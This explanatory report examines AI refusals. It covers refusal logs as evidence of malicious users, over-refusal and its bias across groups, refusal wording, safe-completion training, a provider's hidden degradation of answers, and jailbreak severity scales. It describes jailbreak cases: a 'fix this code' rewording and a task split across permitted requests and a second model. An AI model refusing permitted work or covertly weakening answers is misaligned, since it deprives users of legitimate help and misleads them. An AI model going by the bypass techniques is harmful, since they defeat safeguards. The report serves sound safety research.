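Refusal rates can also vary with a user's language and education. *The Refusal Audit* cites an MIT study in which one leading model declined 11% of questions for less-educated, non-native English speakers and 3.6% for a comparison group. If a similar gap exists in a workplace, an innocent employee with imperfect English is about three times as likely to appear in the log.

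*HealMed* (2026), a test of models on medical questions in nine languages, found far fewer refusals. GPT-4o refused only 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%), but 14 of those were in Zulu or Swahili. GPT-5.4 refused two questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Newer models may have largely removed this gap, though the study counted only outright refusals.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* tested persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a member of some social group. False refusals varied with the persona in tasks such as judging whether a text is polite, but this doesn't show how models treat real users from those groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful prompts about different groups. Models refused more often when the prompt targeted Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender people, and less often when it targeted, for example, Canadians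 or men. Two equally hostile users could therefore have different numbers of refusals on record, depending on which group they targeted.

### From a refusal to a probability

How much a refusal should raise suspicion about an account depends on the share of all accounts that are malicious (the base rate), the share of malicious accounts that draw a refusal, and the share of harmless accounts that do. The figures in the following example are invented.

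Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. In a given week, 60 of the malicious accounts (60%) and 2,997 of the 99,900 harmless ones (3%) receive at least one refusal. About 2% of the accounts with a refusal (60 of 3,057) are then malicious.

A refusal is useful evidence that an account is malicious. Refusals are 20 times as common among malicious accounts as among harmless ones (a likelihood ratio of 20), so a refusal raises the probability that an account is malicious from 0.1% to 2%. But anyone who treated all 3,057 account holders who received a refusal as suspects would be wrong in 98% of cases.

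It is easier to add more evidence if the same calculation is done with odds. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a refusal, with its likelihood ratio of 20, raises them to 20 to 999. Suppose that 40% of the malicious accounts with a refusal also show repeated disguised rewording, compared with 2% of the harmless ones. This second signal also has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds to 400 to 999, a probability of about 29%. That leaves 24 malicious accounts and about 60 harmless ones. A team could investigate these 84 accounts in a week, though most of the account holders would be innocent.

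Now suppose the provider widens its safety margin, so that 10% of harmless accounts draw a refusal. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 6, and the results change accordingly:

| Probability that the account is malicious | 3% of harmless accounts draw a refusal | 10% of harmless accounts draw a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After a refusal | 2% | 0.6% |
| After a refusal and an independent second signal | 29% | 11% |

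The figures can fall even if no user behaves differently. The wider margin may well be the right choice for safety, since it inconveniences each harmless user only a little and may stop a few attacks, but it makes every refusal weaker evidence about the person who made the request.

An employer that has vetted its staff might assume that only one account in 10,000 is malicious. With the narrower margin, the probability that an account is malicious would be about 0.2% after a refusal and about 4% after a refusal plus the second signal.

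The share of harmless accounts that draw a refusal is probably higher than the assumed 3%. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but people have many sessions. If every session independently carried a 5% chance, 64% of people with 20 sessions in a week would trigger a safeguard at least once. In practice, refusals cluster by type of work, so a chemist gets them constantly while a copywriter never does. This clustering lowers the overall share of users affected, but it means that refusals fall disproportionately on people in fields like chemistry.

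### Signals that overlap

The increase from 2% to 29% is correct only if the second signal's likelihood ratio is 20 among accounts that have already had a request refused. A company could easily get this ratio wrong by measuring it among all accounts instead.

Suppose 40% of malicious accounts and 2% of harmless accounts reworded a request to disguise it. The ratio is again 20. But people usually reword a request because it has just been refused. If all the rewording followed refusals, 40 of the 60 malicious accounts with a refusal would have reworded, as would 1,998 of the 2,997 harmless ones, which is two-thirds of each group. The probability that an account with both a refusal and a rewording was malicious would be 40 out of 2,038, still about 2%, so the rewording would add no information beyond the refusal.

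Repeated refusals overlap in much the same way. If the bank programmer's code triggers a cyber classifier on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, because the code and the classifier are the same. A system that treated the two refusals as independent would raise its estimate for the programmer from 2% to 29% after two days of work on one file. Elastic's threshold of three refusals in a day has the same weakness, since one harmless project can easily produce three.

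Signals add more evidence when they have separate causes. For example, a login from a country where the account's owner has never worked has little to do with how a classifier evaluates code. The same is true of a check with the programmer's manager, who may settle the question in a minute. An employer has an advantage over the provider here because it knows what work it assigned.

### Rewording after a refusal

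Confused, curious and malicious users may all try again after a refusal, but for different reasons.

A confused user wants the original task done and doesn't know what went wrong. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' conversations, describes a student who pasted in an interview question about why the candidate was qualified for a job. ChatGPT replied that, as an AI, it had no qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question, received an outline, and went on to get a sample answer. Another student, whose request failed because ChatGPT couldn't see some images, insulted it and left. Both refusals concerned what the system could do, the kind Tenable tries to filter out, but people presumably react similarly to mistaken safety refusals. When confused users rephrase a request, the new version tends to be clearer about what they want.

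Some confused users send the same request again, and sometimes that works. Jordan took the harmless and controversial prompts that models had refused and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, about 2% to 15% of these prompts got a mix of refusals and answers. He considers these shares rough because they depend heavily on how one treats replies that the judges disagreed about. Still, when a safeguard is inconsistent, repeating a request word for word isn't much evidence of anything.

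A curious user who wants to know where the limit is may try a role-play, then a joke, then a trick from social media, often changing the subject along the way. These attempts can look worse in a log than a serious attacker's, because someone who is only playing has no reason to be discreet. Many usage policies forbid even playful attempts, but they show little about whether the person would use a harmful answer.

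A malicious user keeps the same goal but changes the apparent purpose, as one attacker did by telling Gemini about an invented security contest. Such rewording is suspicious because the new description is false, but the text alone rarely shows this.

Contradictions between versions are better evidence. Someone who is a student in one message and a hired tester in the next, with the same target in both, has lied at least once. Confusion is also unlikely to explain a long series of attempts to disguise the same request in different ways. A reviewer therefore needs the whole sequence, because the student with the interview question and the attacker with the invented contest can have the same number of refusals.

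### Harmful use that leaves no refusal

When a jailbreak works at the first attempt, the log contains an answer and no refusal. The same is true of harmful requests that need no jailbreak, such as translating messages for a scam. Refusal logs therefore over-represent people whose attempts failed. An employee who already has a working technique may not appear in them, unlike one who asks outright for ransomware.

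In the worked example, 40 of the 100 malicious accounts drew no refusals. An account with no refusals has a 0.04% chance of being malicious, less than half the original 0.1%, so a clean record is mildly reassuring on average. But that average includes attackers of very different skill. If skilled attackers draw refusals in only 3% of cases, the same rate as harmless users, a refusal can't distinguish the two. If they draw fewer, a refusal is slight evidence that someone is not a skilled attacker.

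Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, showed how this can happen with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's system card, its testers spent about 74 hours on tasks that required working attacks on publicly documented weaknesses. The safeguards blocked them whenever they stated the objective. In ten sessions, they split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, explanations and small utilities, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

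Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, so the episode may be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. It better illustrates how one provider's logs can show only part of the activity. The provider of Fable 5.1 would have seen a series of permitted requests, and the provider of the second model would have seen the rest. An employer with access to both sets of records might notice the connection, but refusal counts would not reveal it.

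Safeguards can also intervene without producing a refusal. For example, Fable 5's original policy was to degrade some answers without telling the user. Neither a phrase rule nor a search for stop reasons would have detected those answers. On June 11, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic was abandoning the policy.

The largest gap may be in what the safeguards cover. Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover most fraud, and an employee who uses an AI assistant to falsify invoices may ask it only for spreadsheet formulas and polite emails. An employer that relied mainly on refusals to detect misconduct would watch its security engineers closely and miss this kind of fraud.

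### Using refusals to find faults in the product

A refusal log can be very useful for finding faults in the safeguards, even if it is a poor way to find malicious users. In the worked example, about 98% of the accounts with a refusal are harmless. That is a serious problem for an investigator, but it gives a developer nearly 3,000 accounts to study for places where the safeguards get in people's way. Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of review, because nobody comes under suspicion if a reviewer misjudges a refusal.

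*Your Refusal Logs Are a Product Backlog in Disguise* divides refusals into four kinds. Some are correct, as when someone asks for illegal content. Others are over-refusals of harmless requests. A third kind comes from missing capabilities, such as access to a tool. The fourth comes from policies that forbid something many users need for legitimate reasons, and the usual example is medical information. Each kind needs a different fix. Developers can retrain a classifier that blocks harmless requests, but if a policy is too strict, whoever wrote it has to decide whether to change it.

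The essay recommends recording what the user did after a refusal. Someone who tries three phrasings has shown a strong need that the product doesn't meet. Elastic's rule would list the same user for investigation if each of the model's replies contained the phrase the rule looks for. Such a user may have an unmet need or may be misusing the tool, but because malicious accounts are rare, an unmet need is usually the better first guess.

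*The Refusal Audit* describes a procedure for separating correct refusals from mistaken ones. A reviewer reads a sample of refused prompts and decides whether a well-calibrated assistant should have helped, ignoring what the system did. The sample should cover medical, legal, financial and security requests separately, because a random sample would mostly contain whatever the system refuses most often. The team also keeps a fixed set of 200 to 500 prompts that the product should never refuse, and reruns them on every new version. The team must record refusals as the user sees them, because a filter placed after the model can replace its answer with a refusal that doesn't appear in the model's own log.

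Such a review might show the bank that most of its cyber refusals come from the payments team and concern the bank's own code. The bank can't retrain Anthropic's classifier, but it can report the pattern, move the team to a newer model or apply for verified access. Comparing refusal rates across groups of staff could also show whether the system serves some groups worse than others. *Your Refusal Logs Are a Product Backlog in Disguise* warns that a higher refusal rate for one group on harmless requests reflects the classifier's behavior, not the group's.

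When one log serves both purposes, employees who believe that every refusal goes to the security team may avoid the tool for legitimate work or move to a private account that the employer can't see. The essay suggests storing the category of a refused request and the user's next step, and keeping the full text only when it is required for an audit. The category and next step are enough to find most faults but not to judge an individual, because distinguishing an honest retry from a disguised one requires the wording and context.

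## What a refusal tells users and attackers

The bank's log records only that a refusal happened, but the programmer who made the request also gets a message. An honest user reads it to decide whether to drop the request, reword it or ask for permission, and an attacker can use it to decide what to try next.

### What an honest user can learn

A refusal may mean that a request is dangerous, that it breaks a rule, or only that a filter matched it to a category. Someone who asks about mixing two cleaning products may need to know that the fumes are poisonous. Someone who asks for the full text of a new novel only needs to know that copyright is the reason for the refusal. The bank programmer needs to know that a cyber classifier flagged the code, because rewording the request or getting verified access might solve the problem.

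*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) condenses a taxonomy of 16 kinds of refusal that von Recum and colleagues published in 2024. The taxonomy separates things a model should not do from things it cannot do. The "should not" group covers developers' instructions, legal compliance, hazardous information, privacy and content unsuitable for work. The "cannot" group covers missing tools, missing skills, faulty questions and missing information.

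These categories are hard to apply to a real refusal. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise a report and a magazine article on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, both freely available online, and mentioned only "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised them. El Touny thought Copilot's refusal could reflect a developer's instruction, a concern about hazardous information or a filter for graphic material. In another case, ChatGPT cited safety when it refused a question about the US government's AI Action Plan, then answered a reworded version. El Touny could not fit that refusal into any category. These are anecdotes, but in both cases the user had no good way to find out what had triggered the refusal.

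The reasons stated in refusals can also mislead. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to sort the refusals by stated reason. About 70% cited ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% a lack of ability. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 72 of 77 refusals.

Li and colleagues note that ethical reasons and rules overlap, because providers base many of their rules on ethical judgements. Users can still take them very differently, since "this would be wrong" criticises the user, while "my guidelines don't allow this" attributes the refusal to the provider's rules. All the prompts in the study were harmful, so it doesn't show how often models moralise about harmless ones. But a mistaken refusal can sound like an accusation, as when Fable 5's classifier blocked a school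 question about giraffes and the error message mentioned an apparent policy violation.

### Why providers withhold reasons

If a refusal explains that the classifier allows searches for a security hole but blocks requests for code that exploits it, the programmer can ask only for the search. An attacker who gets the same explanation learns which part of the task to disguise or take to another model. The provider can't reserve the explanation for honest users, because it often doesn't know who they are.

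Withholding the reason for a refusal doesn't stop attackers from learning from it, because automated attacks can use a plain yes or no, as CNAS notes. It may even hurt honest users more than attackers. Honest users usually give up after one or two attempts, while an attacker can make thousands and work out much of the reason from the results. Even so, a precise explanation reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs, and each attempt gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. Naming a broad category such as "cyber" seems a reasonable compromise, since someone who asks for malware already knows the subject is sensitive.

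Providers have four main designs to choose from:

| Design | What an honest user learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | This request failed | This version failed |
| Refusal with reasons | Whether to drop the request, reword it or seek permission | What to disguise |
| Partial safe answer | General information, and sometimes what is missing | How much detail the system will give |
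| Announced switch to a weaker model | A safeguard reacted, and another model answered | A safeguard reacted, and what the weaker model will provide |

### Partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's case for partial answers and opens with an inconsistency in the company's o3 model. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether to refuse largely from the user's apparent intent, which a small change in wording can alter.

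Safe-completion training focuses on the model's answer rather than the user's request. OpenAI first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless requests, general guidance without operational detail on restricted subjects, and refusals with a brief reason and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. The model then practises, and OpenAI rates each answer's helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two scores. Useful alternatives count as helpful even if the user asked for something else.

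To use invented scores as an example, a detailed but dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 and 1, which multiply to 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives might get 0.6 and 1, which multiply to 0.6. Training therefore moves the model away from flat refusals without rewarding dangerous help.

OpenAI tested this by training and comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. An AI grader assessed answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

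In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. It had little effect on safety when prompts were plainly harmless or plainly malicious, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

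Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled experiment is the better evidence for the training method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with little change in overall safety. On malicious prompts, the AI grader's helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. That rise is less impressive than it looks, because flat refusals get the lowest mark by definition and almost any added advice would raise the score.

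OpenAI also graded each answer separately, so its figures don't show whether an attacker could combine several partial answers into a dangerous one, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with permitted answers from Fable 5.1 and help from a second model. Partial answers suit honest users with ambiguous questions, but providers still need to watch for patterns across conversations.

### How people react to refusals

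For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot answers each. Each question came with a motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance, and participants rated qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration on seven-point scales.

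Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. They liked partial compliance next best, and it lowered ratings of positive qualities by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with an explanation came third, slightly ahead of refusals that redirected to a related subject. Overall, the assigned motive made almost no difference compared with whether the answer matched what the participant expected.

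However, the researchers made their partially compliant answers deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing, and describe the effect as "an illusion of compliance". Participants rated these answers as more transparent than a flat refusal, although only the flat refusal made clear that the chatbot had declined. They may have liked the vague answers partly because they didn't recognise them as refusals. GPT-5 is more open in OpenAI's published example, where it states which fireworks details it will not provide, then points professionals to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

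The participants were also acting out motives in single exchanges with prewritten answers. Someone who needs the information for work might react differently to a vague answer, especially after relying on it. And a provider shouldn't try to please everyone, since participants disliked refusals most when they were playing malicious users and the refusal was correct.

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found short refusals more frustrating and less useful than responses that explained or redirected. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) notes that reactions to refusals depend on tone as well as content, and that few researchers have studied refusals tailored to a particular field.

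In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% for models from early 2026. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals included substantive alternative help. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm described the request or the user's intent as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues studied only the wording, not its effect on users. Still, a clear refusal doesn't need to criticise someone in distress. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an attempt to keep refusals explicit while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

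### Announced and hidden switches

At launch, Anthropic argued that Fable 5's switch to a weaker model was a far better experience for users than an outright refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users of its apps see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no substitute answer.

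The notice may not help the user find the cause. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The bank programmer could reword a question several times when the trigger was a comment in an old file. Anthropic tells users who want to return to Fable that editing their previous message "often helps". Before treating a reworded request as suspicious, an employer should consider that the employee may be following the provider's advice.

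At launch, a safeguard weakened Fable 5's help with building leading AI models without notifying users. Willison (2026) quoted the system card's statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic planned to make the answers less effective by changing the prompt or adjusting the model.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden restriction "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage".

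The 0.03% figure understates the problem, because a user who gets a poor answer about AI development can't tell whether Anthropic weakened it. A researcher might abandon a good idea after the model seemed unable to make it work. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study liked answers that hid a refusal, but Fable 5's users knew Anthropic might be withholding something.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a fuller statement quoted by Willison, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. Hidden safeguards, it said, can target requests more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now switch openly to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology do.

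Hiding the safeguard made it harder for attackers to learn from refusals, because they couldn't recognise them. But it also made the product less trustworthy for everyone who worked on the subject. With the visible version, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. That drawback is easier to accept, because users who know about a mistaken block can report it or use another tool.

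### Whether a refusal can serve as a warning

Refusal rates reflect danger to some extent. Li and colleagues found that models failed to comply with 95% of prompts about violent crimes, compared with 47% of those seeking specialised advice. But someone who asks for help with a violent crime probably already knows the request is dangerous. A warning would be more useful on a technical question whose risks the user doesn't understand, but models often answer such questions inconsistently.

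Different models can respond differently to the same request. In Li and colleagues' study, models fully or partly answered between 8% and 38% of the 200 harmful prompts, depending on the model. Jordan found that even the same model sometimes responds differently when a request is repeated. Responses can also change over time because Anthropic keeps adjusting its classifiers.

A refusal may also depend on the user's account. Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". This could spare trusted users some mistaken refusals, but two people could then get different answers to the same question, and a user couldn't read a refusal simply as a judgement of the request.

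Treating an answer as a sign of safety is also risky. Someone working with fireworks could have received complete instructions from o3 and assumed the task was safe for an amateur. GPT-5 referred the user to a licensed pyrotechnician and the relevant safety standards, which is a much clearer warning than a refusal alone. The bank programmer can take a cyber refusal as a reason to check that the work is authorised, but not as evidence that the code is dangerous.

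## How severe a jailbreak is

When a safeguard fails, the provider has to decide whether to fix it in the next update or take the model offline until it is fixed. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about which to do after a jailbreak of Fable 5. They had no common scale for measuring the jailbreak's severity, and Anthropic has since proposed one.

### The Fable 5 episode

After Fable 5's release on June 9, researchers at Amazon tested it on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, described the tests in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

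A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so with the second request the researchers got much of what Fable 5 had just refused them. Anthropic later said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may have been one of the scripts Moussouris mentioned, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack again.

US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive, the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. According to CNAS, it did so when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration said the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

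The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other officials spoke with the administration after learning the controls were coming. They argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

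In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow potential jailbreak. It wrote that applying that standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. But it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

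Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review the Amazon report. She had previously worked at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles, according to Fortune (2026). Techzine reported that she said she was the only outside expert to have read the report and that no jailbreak had occurred. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her and called Fable 5's behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

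Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that roughly 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

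Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the remedy for the 18-day standoff as one filter for one technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

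### What an attacker would have gained

Anthropic's best argument is that attackers didn't need Fable 5 for the tasks in the report. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, a criminal would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for these tasks.

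It's less clear what else the technique could have done. Amazon's researchers tested it on flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, which can show that a safeguard has a gap but not what the most capable attacker could do with it. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An official could reasonably have worried that asking Fable 5 to "fix this code" would also turn up serious flaws that no other model could find.

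Anthropic replied that the reported technique had exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. But the report could hardly have shown those abilities if all the flaws in it were easy to find. A better test would have used the same request on code with flaws that weaker models consistently miss. CAISI may have done something like this before the government lifted the controls, but the public accounts don't describe its tests in enough detail to tell.

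Moussouris's claim that there was no jailbreak is partly right. Anthropic classes the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign, so Fable 5 was supposed to help with much of what the researchers asked. Its earlier refusal to review the code was probably the mistake, caused by the large safety margin. But Anthropic does intend to block exploit writing, so its eventual label of "minor jailbreak" seems fairer than "no jailbreak", though neither label would justify a worldwide shutdown.

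The US had imposed no export controls on GPT-5.5 after an apparently broader jailbreak. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found this universal jailbreak in April 2026, within six hours of starting to test the model. There were reasons to treat the two cases differently, since GPT-5.5 is less capable and the institute was testing its safeguards, not planning an attack. But without a common scale for severity, nobody outside the government could tell whether it had acted on those reasons.

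The new classifier probably hindered people who repair code more than it hindered attackers, who could get the same help from Haiku 4.5.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Providers need a way to decide which jailbreaks matter most, because there will always be more of them and they can't all be treated as emergencies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

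In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the scale with companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected partners access to Mythos, and it named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
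| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

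Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, and ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. If an experienced jailbreaker spends a week getting a model to write an attack that would impress professional hackers, the capability gain is high but the ease of weaponization is low.

The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs enough expertise to identify those two. Anthropic would lower the score because the model has not replaced that expertise.

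The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, assessors stop scoring and rate it CJS-0, however well known or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can use their judgement to raise but not lower.

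They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. They could also do so if the provider couldn't quickly fix the jailbreak, or if combining it with another unfixed jailbreak made it much more dangerous.

According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's examples cover the whole range, from CJS-0 for help with a tutorial-level SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) to CJS-4 for a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour.

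The Amazon jailbreak shows how much a severity rating depends on the capability gain score. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the gain is probably zero and the finding is CJS-0. If another assessor thought Fable 5 found the flaws slightly faster or more reliably than other models did, and scored the gain 1, the other three scores would count too. Discoverability would be very high, since programmers already type "fix this code" and it was in the headlines by June 15. Ease of weaponization would be harder to score, because the request was simple but the scripts took several manual steps.

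A one-point disagreement can therefore change the total by much more than one point. The rule has a good purpose, because a famous jailbreak that gives attackers nothing shouldn't outrank a dangerous one. But it makes the total depend heavily on whether attackers are judged to gain nothing or a little, which is where Anthropic and a worried government are most likely to disagree.

### The same output at two dates

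Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software that records what other programs do. In December 2021 people discovered that specially crafted text could make Log4j contact an outside server and run code specified by that server, as *Log4shell* explains. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to log such text.

Anthropic imagines a case in which someone jailbroke a model in December 2021 and it found Log4Shell before anyone else, at a time when no other tool or model could have found the flaw. The capability gain would have been large, so the jailbreak would have received a serious level.

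Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell in the same code. The flaw is public and scanners already detect it, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

Log4Shell is still a critical problem for any company that runs the vulnerable version. Wiz's *GHSA-mf4f-j588-5xm8*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives it a score of 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. The CJS level measures only how much the jailbreak helps someone exploit the flaw.

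A jailbreak's severity can also rise. A technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but that score could reach the maximum within a day if the prompt leaks. A CJS level is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the assessment and a list of the tools the assessor compared.

### CNAS's axes

CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would have the US government assess jailbreaks on four axes:

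- Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in the same field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an AI agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from minor or already available help to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

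Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent of depth, which matters because an attacker can do more with an agent that keeps working than with one forbidden answer. According to CNAS, Fable 5's system card reported that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. The scale might capture part of this difference under ease of weaponization, which rises when the model does more of the work, but an assessor could easily miss it.

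CNAS's universality measure also covers more than Anthropic's breadth measure. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of hacking request could get the top breadth score on the CJS scale, but it would rank lower on CNAS's axis than one that also unlocked help with biological weapons.

CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the overall risk. Responses range from patching the individual jailbreak to checking users' identities or, at the extreme, ending public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their own security. CNAS avoids false precision by not adding the four assessments together, but it gives no rule for weighing broad, mild jailbreaks against narrow, dangerous ones, so two officials with the same facts could reach different conclusions.

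CNAS's better idea may be its procedure, under which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, and test it on models from across the industry before rating it. In the Fable 5 case, those tests would have supplied two missing facts: whether other models could do the same work, and whether the technique could elicit anything more dangerous.

### What CVSS does differently

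CVSS is the obvious precedent for a jailbreak scale, and Anthropic cites it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the official specification, divides the characteristics of a software flaw into four groups:

- Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay constant over time and between users.
- Threat metrics describe what changes over time.
- Environmental metrics describe a particular user's situation.
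- Supplemental metrics provide further information.

An assessor starts with the base metrics and assumes the worst for threat and environment, which gives a score from 0 to 10. Information about actual threats and a user's own systems can then refine the score.

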